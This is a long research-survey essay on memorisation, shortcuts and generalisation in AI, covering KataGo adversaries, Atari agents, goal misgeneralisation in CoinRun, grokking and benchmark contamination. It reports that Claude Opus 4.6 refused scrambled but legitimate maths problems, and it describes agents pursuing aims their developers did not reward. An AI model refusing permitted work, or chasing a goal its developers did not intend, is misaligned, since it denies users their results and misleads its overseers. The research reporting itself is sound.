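KataGo plays superbly in a huge number of positions it has never seen, so it does much more than look up stored moves. But it trained on the kinds of positions that arise when it plays itself, and those games presumably rarely tested whether a ring of stones was safe.

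To fix this weakness, KataGo's developer began training it on these positions too in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the result, along with two other defences, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The retrained KataGo defended well against the original adversary. But when the team trained that line of adversaries further, the latest one won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary found a different blunder, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched fewer positions per move but still played at a superhuman level.

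Next, the team trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender almost always beat the attackers from earlier rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's training compute, then won 81% of games against it, though the attacker was less effective when the defender searched more. For the third defence, the team replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The new program played at a professional level but lost to the same kind of attack. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it.

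Most of the successful new attacks still used a ring, but varied its size, its position and the stones inside it. These changes make the attack no harder for a person to stop, because a player who has understood the danger once can recognise it in each variant. The defended programs, by contrast, mostly learned to handle the variants they had trained on. This is close to what Chollet's comparison predicts. The contest was unequal, though, because the adversaries could practise against a frozen opponent for as long as they liked, and nobody has tested a human player in that way.

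### Agents that fail when the game gets easier

When an agent does badly in an altered game, it may be because the altered game is harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoided this problem by making Atari games easier. They changed values in the console's memory while a game was running. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and falling coconuts that can kill the player.

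Several kinds of agent played 15 altered games without further training. The best of the standard agents, IMPALA, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, and the others did worse. All the agents had trained with sticky actions, which evidently did not prevent this kind of overfitting.

Such a failure can happen in Pong. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that agents use the opponent's paddle to decide where to move their own. This shortcut stops working if the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The usual inspection method, which highlights the parts of the screen that most influence the agent, did not expose the problem because it highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

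About 130 people also took part. Each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. Average scores rose from the original to the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police who constantly chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. Blüml and colleagues chose these 15 changes partly because most agents did badly on them, and the human players could keep learning during their 15 minutes, while the agents could not. IMPALA's average also stayed above expert human level across a larger set of altered games, so a big drop did not always mean poor play. But neither the selection nor the extra learning explains why agents got worse at crossing a road when the traffic stopped.

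Built-in knowledge helped to some extent. Changes of colour hardly affected agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of a raw image, but most changes to the gameplay still did. The most robust type, which chooses its actions with a decision tree, lost less than 30% of its score on 9 of the 15 games.

These results confirm that standard agents in 2025 still had the weaknesses researchers found in 2018. They apply to agents that learn a single game from scratch. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games shows that a system with broad earlier training can do far better, so the Atari failures don't show the limits of AI in general.

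### When the skill carries over but the aim does not

In the original CoinRun experiments, the coin was at the right-hand end of every level, including the test levels. An agent could therefore solve 98% of new levels without learning anything about coins. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still avoided monsters and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

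Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent remains competent in the new situation but its behaviour serves a different aim from the one its developers rewarded. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent dies, gets stuck or does nothing sensible. The Zelda agents that scored below random play on new levels seem to have failed in capability. KataGo's loss of its ring also looks like a capability failure, because misjudging which stones are in danger is a failure of skill at Go.

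A score alone often cannot show whether an agent is seeking the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same problem, found that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that only cycled at random through three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%, because a character that keeps moving right often runs into the coin by accident.

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent had instead learned to head for the wall at the end of the level, since the coin had always been next to one. They made the wall passable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept going right. Yet the part of the agent that predicts future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, which suggests that it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

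The team found the same pattern in other games. In one, an agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the team reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key, although half of them were now useless.

Langosco and colleagues give a formal test for whether such behaviour is goal-directed, which could otherwise seem like guesswork. The test applies when the agent's reward in the new situation is low. It compares two probabilities of the path τ that the agent takes: p_agt(τ), averaged over agents that pursue various possible goals, and p_dev(τ), averaged over programs that follow various fixed policies without pursuing any goal. If p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation.

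The researchers tested this calculation in a small grid. One program had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation gave a 7% probability that this program was pursuing a goal, compared with 99.99% for one that reliably went to where the goal used to be. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments, so in CoinRun they had to rely on experiments such as the one with the passable wall.

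More varied training reduces the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ignored the coin much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to seek them anywhere. In a maze where the target had always been in the top right corner, however, the agent kept relying on the location until the target's positions in training covered quite a large area. The researchers also had to know beforehand which feature to vary.

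## When does training find a shortcut, and when does it find the general rule?

Agents in the coin experiments learned to run right, although seeking the coin would have earned the same reward. Moving the coin in a few levels was enough to weaken this habit. Simple arithmetic on a classifier with two features shows how both can happen.

### A classifier with two features

Suppose each case has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two numerical features. The general feature always equals y. The shortcut feature equals 4y in training, so it is just as reliable there and four times as large, much as grass fills more of a photograph than the cow does. The classifier has a weight a for the shortcut and a weight b for the general feature, and its answer is the sign of this score:

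score = a × shortcut + b × general feature

Many pairs of weights get every training case right. A standard way to choose among them is to take the pair with the largest margin, the distance from the boundary between the two classes to the nearest training case. This is the same as finding the smallest weights, measured by a² + b², that give every case a score with the correct sign and a size of at least 1.

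Every training case requires 4a + b ≥ 1. The weights that satisfy this with the smallest sum of squares are a = 4/17 and b = 1/17, and their squares add up to 1/17. A classifier that used only the general feature would need b = 1, and its squared weight would be 17 times that total. A rule based on a large feature can meet the requirement with smaller weights.

If the shortcut reverses at test time, it equals −4y. When y is +1, the score is then −16/17 + 1/17 = −15/17, which has the wrong sign. The same happens when y is −1. The classifier gets every reversed case wrong, even though it gives the general feature some weight.

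If some training cases have the shortcut reversed, they add a second requirement, b − 4a ≥ 1. Adding the two requirements gives b ≥ 1, and the smallest weights are now a = 0 and b = 1, so the largest-margin classifier ignores the shortcut. One reversed case is enough, however many ordinary cases there are.

### Why the shortcut comes first

Developers usually train models by gradient descent, which starts with weights at or near zero and repeatedly changes each one slightly in the direction that reduces the average error. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, cite proofs that linear models trained this way converge to the largest-margin solution when a straight boundary can separate the classes. Convergence can be slow, however, and the classifier may rely on the shortcut for much of that time.

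Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of training cases and is reversed in 10%. At the start, every case influences the weights equally. The net push is proportional to 4 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 3.2 on the shortcut weight and to 1 on the general weight, so the shortcut weight grows 3.2 times as fast at first. With logistic loss, a common measure of error, and a step size of 0.1, the shortcut weight peaks at about 0.48 after 17 steps, when the general weight is about 0.39. The classifier gets reversed cases right only after about a hundred steps. A developer who stopped training after fifty steps would see 90% accuracy on held-out cases, even though the classifier gets every reversed case wrong.

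*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a general condition for this set-up. The shortcut dominates when its strength times (2α − 1) exceeds the strength of the general feature, where α is the share of cases in which the shortcut agrees with the label. Here the strengths are 4 and 1, so the shortcut dominates when 4(2α − 1) > 1, which means it agrees with the label in more than 62.5% of cases.

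The balance shifts later because cases lose influence as the classifier gets them right. Under the logistic measure, a case's influence is 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is its score multiplied by its correct label. When the shortcut weight peaks, m is about 2.3 for an ordinary case and −1.5 for a reversed one, which gives influences of about 0.09 and 0.82. Each reversed case then has nine times the influence of an ordinary one, which exactly offsets the smaller number of reversed cases. After that, the shortcut weight falls while the general weight keeps growing. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that the same thing happens in neural networks. In its account, once the shortcut can no longer improve results on the majority, the minority that contradicts it dominates the updates, and a capable enough model can overcome its initial bias.

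### Gradient starvation

If no training case contradicts the shortcut, this fading influence has the opposite effect. The shortcut gets every case right, so the updates shrink towards zero and the network stops learning before it has picked up the other useful features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues worked out the theory for a simplified kind of network. They also discuss a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can predict all the moves by learning to read the arrows. Learning chess would then not improve its predictions, even though the book contains plenty of information about chess.

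One experiment used pictures of handwritten digits, which a network had to sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). A digit's colour matched its label 80% or 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time in the test. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a network that classified every digit correctly would score 75%. An ordinary network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% in the test, far worse than guessing.

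Pezeshki and colleagues then added a penalty on the size of the network's outputs. Without it, the network can reduce its error by making more confident predictions from colour. The penalty limits that confidence, so learning other features can still reduce the error. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. The penalised network did as badly as the ordinary one on coloured pictures with no digit, which shows that it had still learned the colour rule. But its predictions from colour were less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh them.

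The team chose the settings using the test data, so 68.4% shows what is possible more than what a developer should expect. The penalty also worked on a task of telling blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures. An ordinary network was right 94.6% of the time overall but only 40.4% on blond men, its worst group. With a version of the penalty, worst-group accuracy rose to 83.2% and overall accuracy fell to 91.6%.

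Gradient starvation can also be useful. If the strongest feature works just as well after training, ignoring the weaker ones protects the network from fitting noise.

### Simplicity bias

In the two-feature example, the shortcut had an advantage because it was larger. Shah and colleagues showed that a feature can also have an advantage because it is simpler. They counted a feature as simpler if a boundary using only that feature needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes. One feature was simple, with the positive cases on one side of zero and the negative cases on the other. The complex features arranged the two classes in five alternating bands, which take a boundary of four pieces. Each feature alone was enough to predict the label perfectly.

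To find out which features a trained network used, the team shuffled a feature's values among the test cases, which destroyed its connection to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, but shuffling all the complex features at once had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. When the team removed the simple feature, the networks reached 100% accuracy, which shows that they could learn the complex ones.

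The same thing happened with images that each showed a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always appeared above a car and a one above a truck. Four well-known image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

Shah and colleagues also made the simple feature unreliable, so that it could give at most 95% accuracy while every complex feature still gave 100%. The networks still used the simple feature and scored about 95% on held-out cases. The bias toward simple features therefore hurt performance even on data like the training data, where shortcuts normally do well. Two common remedies, averaging several networks and training on deliberately disturbed inputs, did not help. The datasets were artificial, with unusually sharp contrasts between simple and complex features, and the team only conjectures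 that natural data produces the same failures.

### How available a feature is

Size and simplicity are both examples of what *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls availability, or how easily a network can extract a feature from its input. The paper contrasts availability with predictivity, which is how reliably the feature indicates the label. In its artificial data, the general feature predicted the label 90% of the time, while the predictivity and availability of a shortcut varied. The researchers compared how much each network relied on the shortcut with how much the statistically best classifier would. Even the best classifier can use the shortcut somewhat, so they counted only the excess as bias.

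Networks relied too much on the more available feature, sometimes even when it was less predictive. This bias was larger in deeper networks. When the inputs were pictures in which the colour of a circle and the colour of a square each helped predict the label, a standard image network relied more on the larger shape. Shrinking the background in photographs of birds, or removing its colour, made the network better at identifying birds in unusual surroundings.

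Linear models showed little of this bias, which limits what the two-feature example can explain. A linear classifier relies on a large feature early in training but can correct for this later. Adding one layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a lasting bias. Hermann and colleagues argue that this bias is inevitable in nonlinear networks, though their proof covers only a very wide two-layer network and uses several approximations.

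How available a shortcut is depends on the network's design as well as on the data. In their paper on shortcuts, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network with no built-in knowledge of images to tell stars from moons. Each shape always appeared in particular corners, and the network learned the corners instead of the shapes. A convolutional network's built-in assumption about visual similarity would have prevented this.

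An extra input can determine which rule a network learns, just as the network's design can. Wen and colleagues trained networks on points from the curve 1.5x⁵ + 2x, with x between 0 and 1. In that range the curve is close to 1.5x⁴ + 2x. Some networks also received x⁵ as an input, and others received x⁴. Neither input added information, since a network can compute both powers from x. All the networks fitted the training points about equally well. Between 1 and 2, where the curves separate, the networks given x⁵ followed the true curve with a typical error of 0.24. Those given x⁴ followed the wrong curve just as closely, and their typical error against the true curve was 9.06.

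Whether a network learns a shortcut can also depend on the training procedure. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a newer method that learns strong and weak features at more equal rates, on recognising digits in pictures with a misleading extra pixel. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because it concentrated on the digit, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright. A method that suits one dataset can therefore be the wrong choice for another. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a remedy for simplicity bias and reports that no generic solution was previously known.

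### Do image networks rely on texture?

The best-known claim about shortcuts in image recognition is that networks identify objects by texture, whereas people use shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, and ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, chose it 22.1% of the time.

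The team then repainted the training photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. The original network's reliance on texture therefore came from its training data and not only from its design.

Later researchers have questioned the test. The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave texture an advantage over shape. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that the network's preference for texture rises steadily with the amount of texture in the image. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes how removing the background texture makes networks look more shape-based, although the shapes are unchanged. The human participants answered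 by clicking on outline icons of objects, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information at a time, instead of putting shape and texture in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. They removed texture by smoothing surfaces while keeping the edges, and disrupted shape by cutting a picture into squares and shuffling them. A 3 × 3 grid broke up the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid broke up the parts as well.

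| Share of normal accuracy that remains (%) | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture reduced | 98 | 80 | 87 |
| Overall shape disrupted | 97 | 83 | 94 |
| Local shape disrupted | 76 | 28 | 62 |

By this measure, the basic network depends mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and much less on texture. But shuffling creates artificial edges between the squares, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. The modern training recipe also resembles the test in some ways, because it includes pictures with missing or altered patches.

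In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people often disagreed about what the textures in the original test depicted. When they built a new test from clearer pictures that show either a shape or a texture, ResNet-50's measured preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference. The 0.49 partly depends on their choice of objects, since half the categories were easiest to recognise by shape and half by texture.

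The tests measure different things, so a network can follow texture when it conflicts with shape and still do well without texture. The original result holds for pictures where the two conflict, but it doesn't show that networks rely mainly on texture in ordinary photographs. In the newer results, the basic network still uses a shortcut, because it relies on local parts rather than the whole object, and people coped far better than it did when the parts were broken up.

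### Grokking

In some experiments a network first memorises its training cases and much later finds a general rule. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered this in *Grokking* using modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 8 comes after 7. It trained on some of the equations in a table and had to fill in the rest.

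In the most striking run, a network trained on half the table of equations for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of those equations right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it made very little progress until step 100,000 and approached full accuracy only after almost a million steps. A developer who stopped at step 10,000 would have seen ordinary overfitting.

The delay depended on the amount of training data. For a related task, when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the table from the training data increased the typical time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose nearly together. For a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalise within the time allowed, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

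Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it had in effect stored the training answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it also got the remaining pairs right, by a method that turns addition into rotation:

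1. The network represents each number a as an angle, 2πka/113, by storing the angle's sine and cosine. It does this for several whole numbers k, called frequencies.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of a and b, using the rules of trigonometry, to get the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) and adds up the results for all its frequencies. The answer with the highest total wins.

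The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. With k = 1 alone, an answer off by one would get 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network Nanda and colleagues studied used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, their cosines add up to 5 for the correct answer and about −2 for an answer off by one.

The team tested this account by editing the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. This is unusually direct evidence that a network has replaced stored answers with a general rule, at least for this table. Other networks may solve the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings produced different internal methods.

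### Why the general rule can win

The network's internals changed more gradually than its scores. Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation method developed alongside the stored answers while test accuracy was still low. Test accuracy jumped only when the stored answers faded. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that, until then, the stored answers acted as noise that spoiled the general method's results.

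The stored answers faded because of weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight a little at each step, so that weights fade unless they keep reducing the training error. "Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency", a 2023 paper by Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, develops this into a general account. A network may contain two circuits, or sets of weights that work together, one that memorises and one that generalises. The memorising circuit forms faster, but the general circuit can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it.

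According to this account, the memorising circuit needs larger weights for every additional training case, while the general circuit does not. There should therefore be a critical amount of data above which the general circuit needs smaller weights than the memorising one. Varma's team predicted from this that a network that had already generalised would go back to memorising if it was trained further on a dataset below the critical size. Nobody had reported this before. When they ran the experiment, the network did go back to memorising, and its test accuracy collapsed.

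The same preference for small weights produced the shortcut in the two-feature classifier. The shortcut needed smaller weights than the general rule, and the classifier relied on it until reversed cases made it unusable. In modular addition, no simple shortcut fits the table, so the alternative to the general rule is to store the answers one by one, which takes larger weights as the table fills up.

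*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) measures this trade-off by description length, which is the number of bits needed to state a rule plus the number needed to correct its mistakes. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to state and is wrong in 10% of cases, while the general rule takes 1,000 bits and is never wrong. Correcting the shortcut takes about 0.47 bits per case, so the shortcut has the shorter description up to about 1,900 cases, and the general rule has the shorter one beyond that. If the shortcut is never wrong in training, its description stays shorter however many cases there are. Kasetty and colleagues found that real networks switched between features in the order this theory predicts. They also warn that more data can favor learning a complicated feature of the surroundings that later turns out to be unreliable.

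Researchers still disagree about how grokking works. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or a similar constraint, but Power's team used no weight decay in the division run, so something else must be able to take its place. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) proposes instead that there are far more general solutions than memorising ones, and that training is just slow to reach them. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar sudden improvement in a network that cannot memorise, and suggests that "grokking" may refer to several phenomena.

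Other recent work tries to predict when a model will switch from memorising to generalising. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures how long small transformers take to do each. Consistent grokking begins near the model size where the two times are equal, though the numerical predictions are still imprecise. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) uses 384 combinations of settings to fit a formula for the time of the switch.

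This evidence comes mostly from small, tidy problems. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced grokking with handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but only in a somewhat unusual set-up, and the effect was weaker.

### How many tasks are enough?

Modular addition is one task with many cases. A system that has to handle new tasks can likewise memorise the whole tasks it trained on or learn a method for solving any task of that kind. In 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues measured when a transformer switches from memorising tasks to using a general method. Each task was a hidden formula that multiplies eight input numbers by fixed weights and adds the results, with some noise. The transformer saw a few inputs with their outputs and had to predict the output for a new input.

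A transformer that has memorised its training tasks can work out which of the known formulas best fits the examples, but this fails on a new formula. The general method is ridge regression, a standard statistical technique that estimates any formula's weights from the examples. When the training set contained few formulas, the transformer's predictions matched those of the memorising method. At around 2¹⁴ (about 16,000) formulas, they began to match ridge regression, and the transformer could then handle formulas that weren't in its training set. There are infinitely many possible formulas, so 16,000 is far from a dense sample.

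In 2025 Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues studied the same choice in three kinds of task and found that the threshold also depends on the length of training. Their transformers' behaviour was consistent with a trade-off between how well each method fitted the data and how complex it was. With a moderate number of tasks, a transformer could first generalise and then, with further training on the same tasks, switch to memorising, which is the reverse of grokking. The delay before this switch grew faster than the number of tasks.

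### The storage capacity of language models

Whether a language model could memorise its training data depends partly on how much it can store. John Morris and colleagues measured this in 2025 by training models on random strings of bits. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them. GPT-style models reached a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter, or adjustable number.

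The team then trained models on ordinary text. With small datasets, the models memorised individual passages until they reached their capacity. With datasets larger than that capacity, they stored less about each passage and predicted new text better, which fits the idea that models learn general rules when memorising would take too much capacity.

Current models are far beyond that point. By this estimate, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 would have a capacity of about 29 billion bits. It trained on about 15 trillion word fragments, or about 500 for every bit of capacity, so it cannot have memorised most of its training text. It could still have memorised passages that occur many times, and it could still have learned shortcuts, which take up very little space. The estimate therefore doesn't show how far language models recall familiar problems.

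### Agents trained on billions of tasks

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) is a large-scale test of whether training on varied tasks produces general methods in agents. In 2023, DeepMind trained it in a simulated three-dimensional world with an enormous number of possible tasks. For example, the agent might have to discover which objects turn into something new when they touch, then make a particular object. It got several attempts at each task. Its weights did not change during testing, so any improvement had to come from what it remembered of earlier attempts.

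On tasks it had never seen, AdA tried different actions and used the results to improve within a few minutes, about as fast as human players. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks adapted better than agents trained on 200 million. AdA had learned how to find out what an unfamiliar task requires, which is much more useful than what the game agents learned by overfitting their levels.

Chollet's objection to generated game levels also applies to AdA. Its new tasks took place in the same developer-designed world as its training tasks, with the same kinds of objects and rules, so the results do not show how it would handle a task from outside that world. But they do count against his comparison of neural networks to a lookup table, because a table of 25 billion tasks would contain no procedure for exploring a new one.

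More data can therefore improve generalisation. It can make memorising too demanding or expose a shortcut, and training may then arrive at a rule that works well beyond the cases it has covered. But the amount of data alone doesn't guarantee this. Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcut opportunities, because data collected in the same way repeats the same coincidences. In the two-feature example, a million more cases in which the shortcut equals 4y would leave the largest-margin weights at 4/17 and 1/17, while a single case with the shortcut reversed would change them to 0 and 1.

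## Do language models succeed by recalling familiar problems or by applying general rules?

Language models can memorise passages that occur many times in their training text. These passages often include questions from popular tests, because people copy them into papers, tutorials and forums, usually with the answers. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data contains test questions or close copies of them. Developers can search the data for exact matches, but that misses translated or reworded questions. Outsiders usually cannot search at all, because most companies keep their training data secret.

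A model can also succeed by using a stored pattern, which covers more questions than a remembered answer but fewer than a general rule. Suppose a question says that a shop sold 48 hair clips in April and half as many in May, and asks for the total. A model may have stored the answer, 72, or it may have stored the pattern "take the number and add half of it". The pattern still works if the shop sold 62 clips in April, but it fails if the question asks how many more clips the shop sold in April than in May. A test for stored patterns therefore has to change what the question asks for, because new numbers can expose only a stored answer.

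### School mathematics with altered questions

The best-known case involves GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 school word problems that OpenAI researchers released in 2021. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues had people write GSM1k, a new test of matching difficulty, without help from AI. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions, while the leading models showed little or no gap. Models that were better at reproducing GSM8K's exact wording also tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that some models had seen its questions in training.

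Later that year, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple introduced GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 GSM8K problems into templates whose names and numbers a program can change. These changes reduced accuracy by 0.3% to 9.2%, depending on the model. The team then added clauses that sound relevant but do not affect the answer. In one problem, a man picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The added clause mentions that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. The total is still 190, but some models subtracted the five. Such clauses cut accuracy by 17.5% to 65.7%. These models seem to have learned the shortcut of using every number they are given, since nearly every number in a school problem is needed.

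Newer models are much less sensitive to such changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change to the same 100 problems and found that the stronger models largely handled new formats and wording. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) replaced a problem's whole story but kept its numbers and answer, so a problem about a spreading plague might become one about a rumour. The table gives the change in accuracy from the original GSM8K, in percentage points.

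| Change to the questions | GPT-5, medium reasoning | Average of 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same story in other words | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| New names and numbers (GSM-Symbolic) | −1.3 | −2.4 |
| New story, same numbers | −2.6 | −4.0 |
| Mixed changes, including irrelevant sentences (GSM-Plus) | −3.8 | −5.4 |
| New story added to GSM-Symbolic | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| New story added to GSM-Plus | −9.1 | −13.5 |

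GPT-5, released in 2025, lost only 1.3 points when the names and numbers changed, so stored answers can explain very little of its score. The larger drops are harder to interpret. The team first tried the new stories on three older models and was more likely to discard a story if all three got it right or all three got it wrong, so the remaining stories were disproportionately ones that at least one of these models had got wrong. With the strictest filter, the average drop was about 28%.

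Some rewrites also made a problem harder. In one version a shopper with $1,100 has $11 left, and in another the shopper has 1% of the money left, which takes an extra calculation. A model that fails only the second version may have failed because the problem is longer.

Singh and colleagues did find some direct evidence of stored answers. When a few faulty rewrites accidentally changed the numbers, models sometimes still gave the original answer. They also rewrote three tests in other subjects. Accuracy fell by about 5% on a test from 2022, hardly at all on one from 2024, and not at all on one from November 2025. Contamination would produce this pattern, because older tests have had more time to spread, although the three tests also differ in subject and difficulty.

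Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, altered harder mathematics problems by scrambling the text of questions from AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. One of their 13 methods writes every second line from right to left. Each prompt explained how to decode the text. On average GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while models that anyone can download lost up to 54%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mainly because it refused to answer. Its safety training may have led it to treat scrambled text as an attempted attack.

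Golikov and colleagues conclude that the downloadable models have overfitted to ordinary formatting. But their test can't rule out that the other models rely on stored answers, because a model that decodes the text recovers the original problem and may remember its answer. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of leading models losing accuracy when the content of competition problems changes, though these examples don't show how common such failures are.

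A model cannot have memorised the answers to a newly written exam. In November 2026 reporters gave Claude Opus 5.5 the mathematics and English reading questions from the latest South Korean university entrance exam. *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the model answered all 74 correctly, including 46 in mathematics, and used Python code to check two of them. The free version of ChatGPT got only 32 of the mathematics questions right. The test was informal, and Opus 5.5 could still have learned from many earlier exams of the same kind.

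### Familiar tasks with unusual rules

Researchers can test whether a model relies on stored patterns, as well as stored answers, by changing the rules of a familiar task. In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 and other models to add numbers in base 9, in which each place is worth nine times as much as the place to its right. In ordinary base 10, 27 + 62 = 89. In base 9, 7 + 2 makes nine, so the last digit is 0 and 1 carries over. Then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, so the answer is 100. The method is the same in both bases, except that base 9 carries at nine instead of ten.

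The models did much worse in base 9 than in base 10. The same was true of most of the other tasks, which included chess with the knights' and bishops' starting places swapped, and a version of the programming language Python that counts from 1 instead of 0. Wu's team added simple questions to check that the models understood the unusual rules, so misunderstanding was not the main cause. The models usually did better than chance, which means they had learned something that carried over. But they did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in 9 and 11, so their skill depended on how often they had seen a version of the task. People would also make more mistakes in base 9, at least without practice.

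The same kind of test can change facts instead of rules. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs questions about documents with copies in which invented facts replace the real ones but the reasoning required stays the same. Accuracy was up to 15.7% lower with the invented facts. The wrong answers rarely matched the real facts, so the models were not simply repeating what they remembered. Familiar material seems to have made the reasoning itself more reliable, though *MemoReason* does not explain why.

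*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) used 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver infers the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. When the researchers altered the evidence, three leading models gave answers that contradicted it. They may have remembered the published solutions or relied on habits from more widely used languages. The experiment did not include the models' extended reasoning modes, which might have helped.

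*TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on simulated laboratory research based on published studies, had a more encouraging result. It kept the wording of some tasks the same but changed the hidden fact that the agent had to discover, such as the cause of a problem. In 8 of the 10 cases that could be judged, the agent's conclusion followed the new fact. Claude Fable 5.2 could name the published source of 16 tasks but recalled the source's conclusion for only one. The sample of ten cases is small, but it shows agents using new evidence on problems whose original versions had been published.

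### How much does contamination raise a score?

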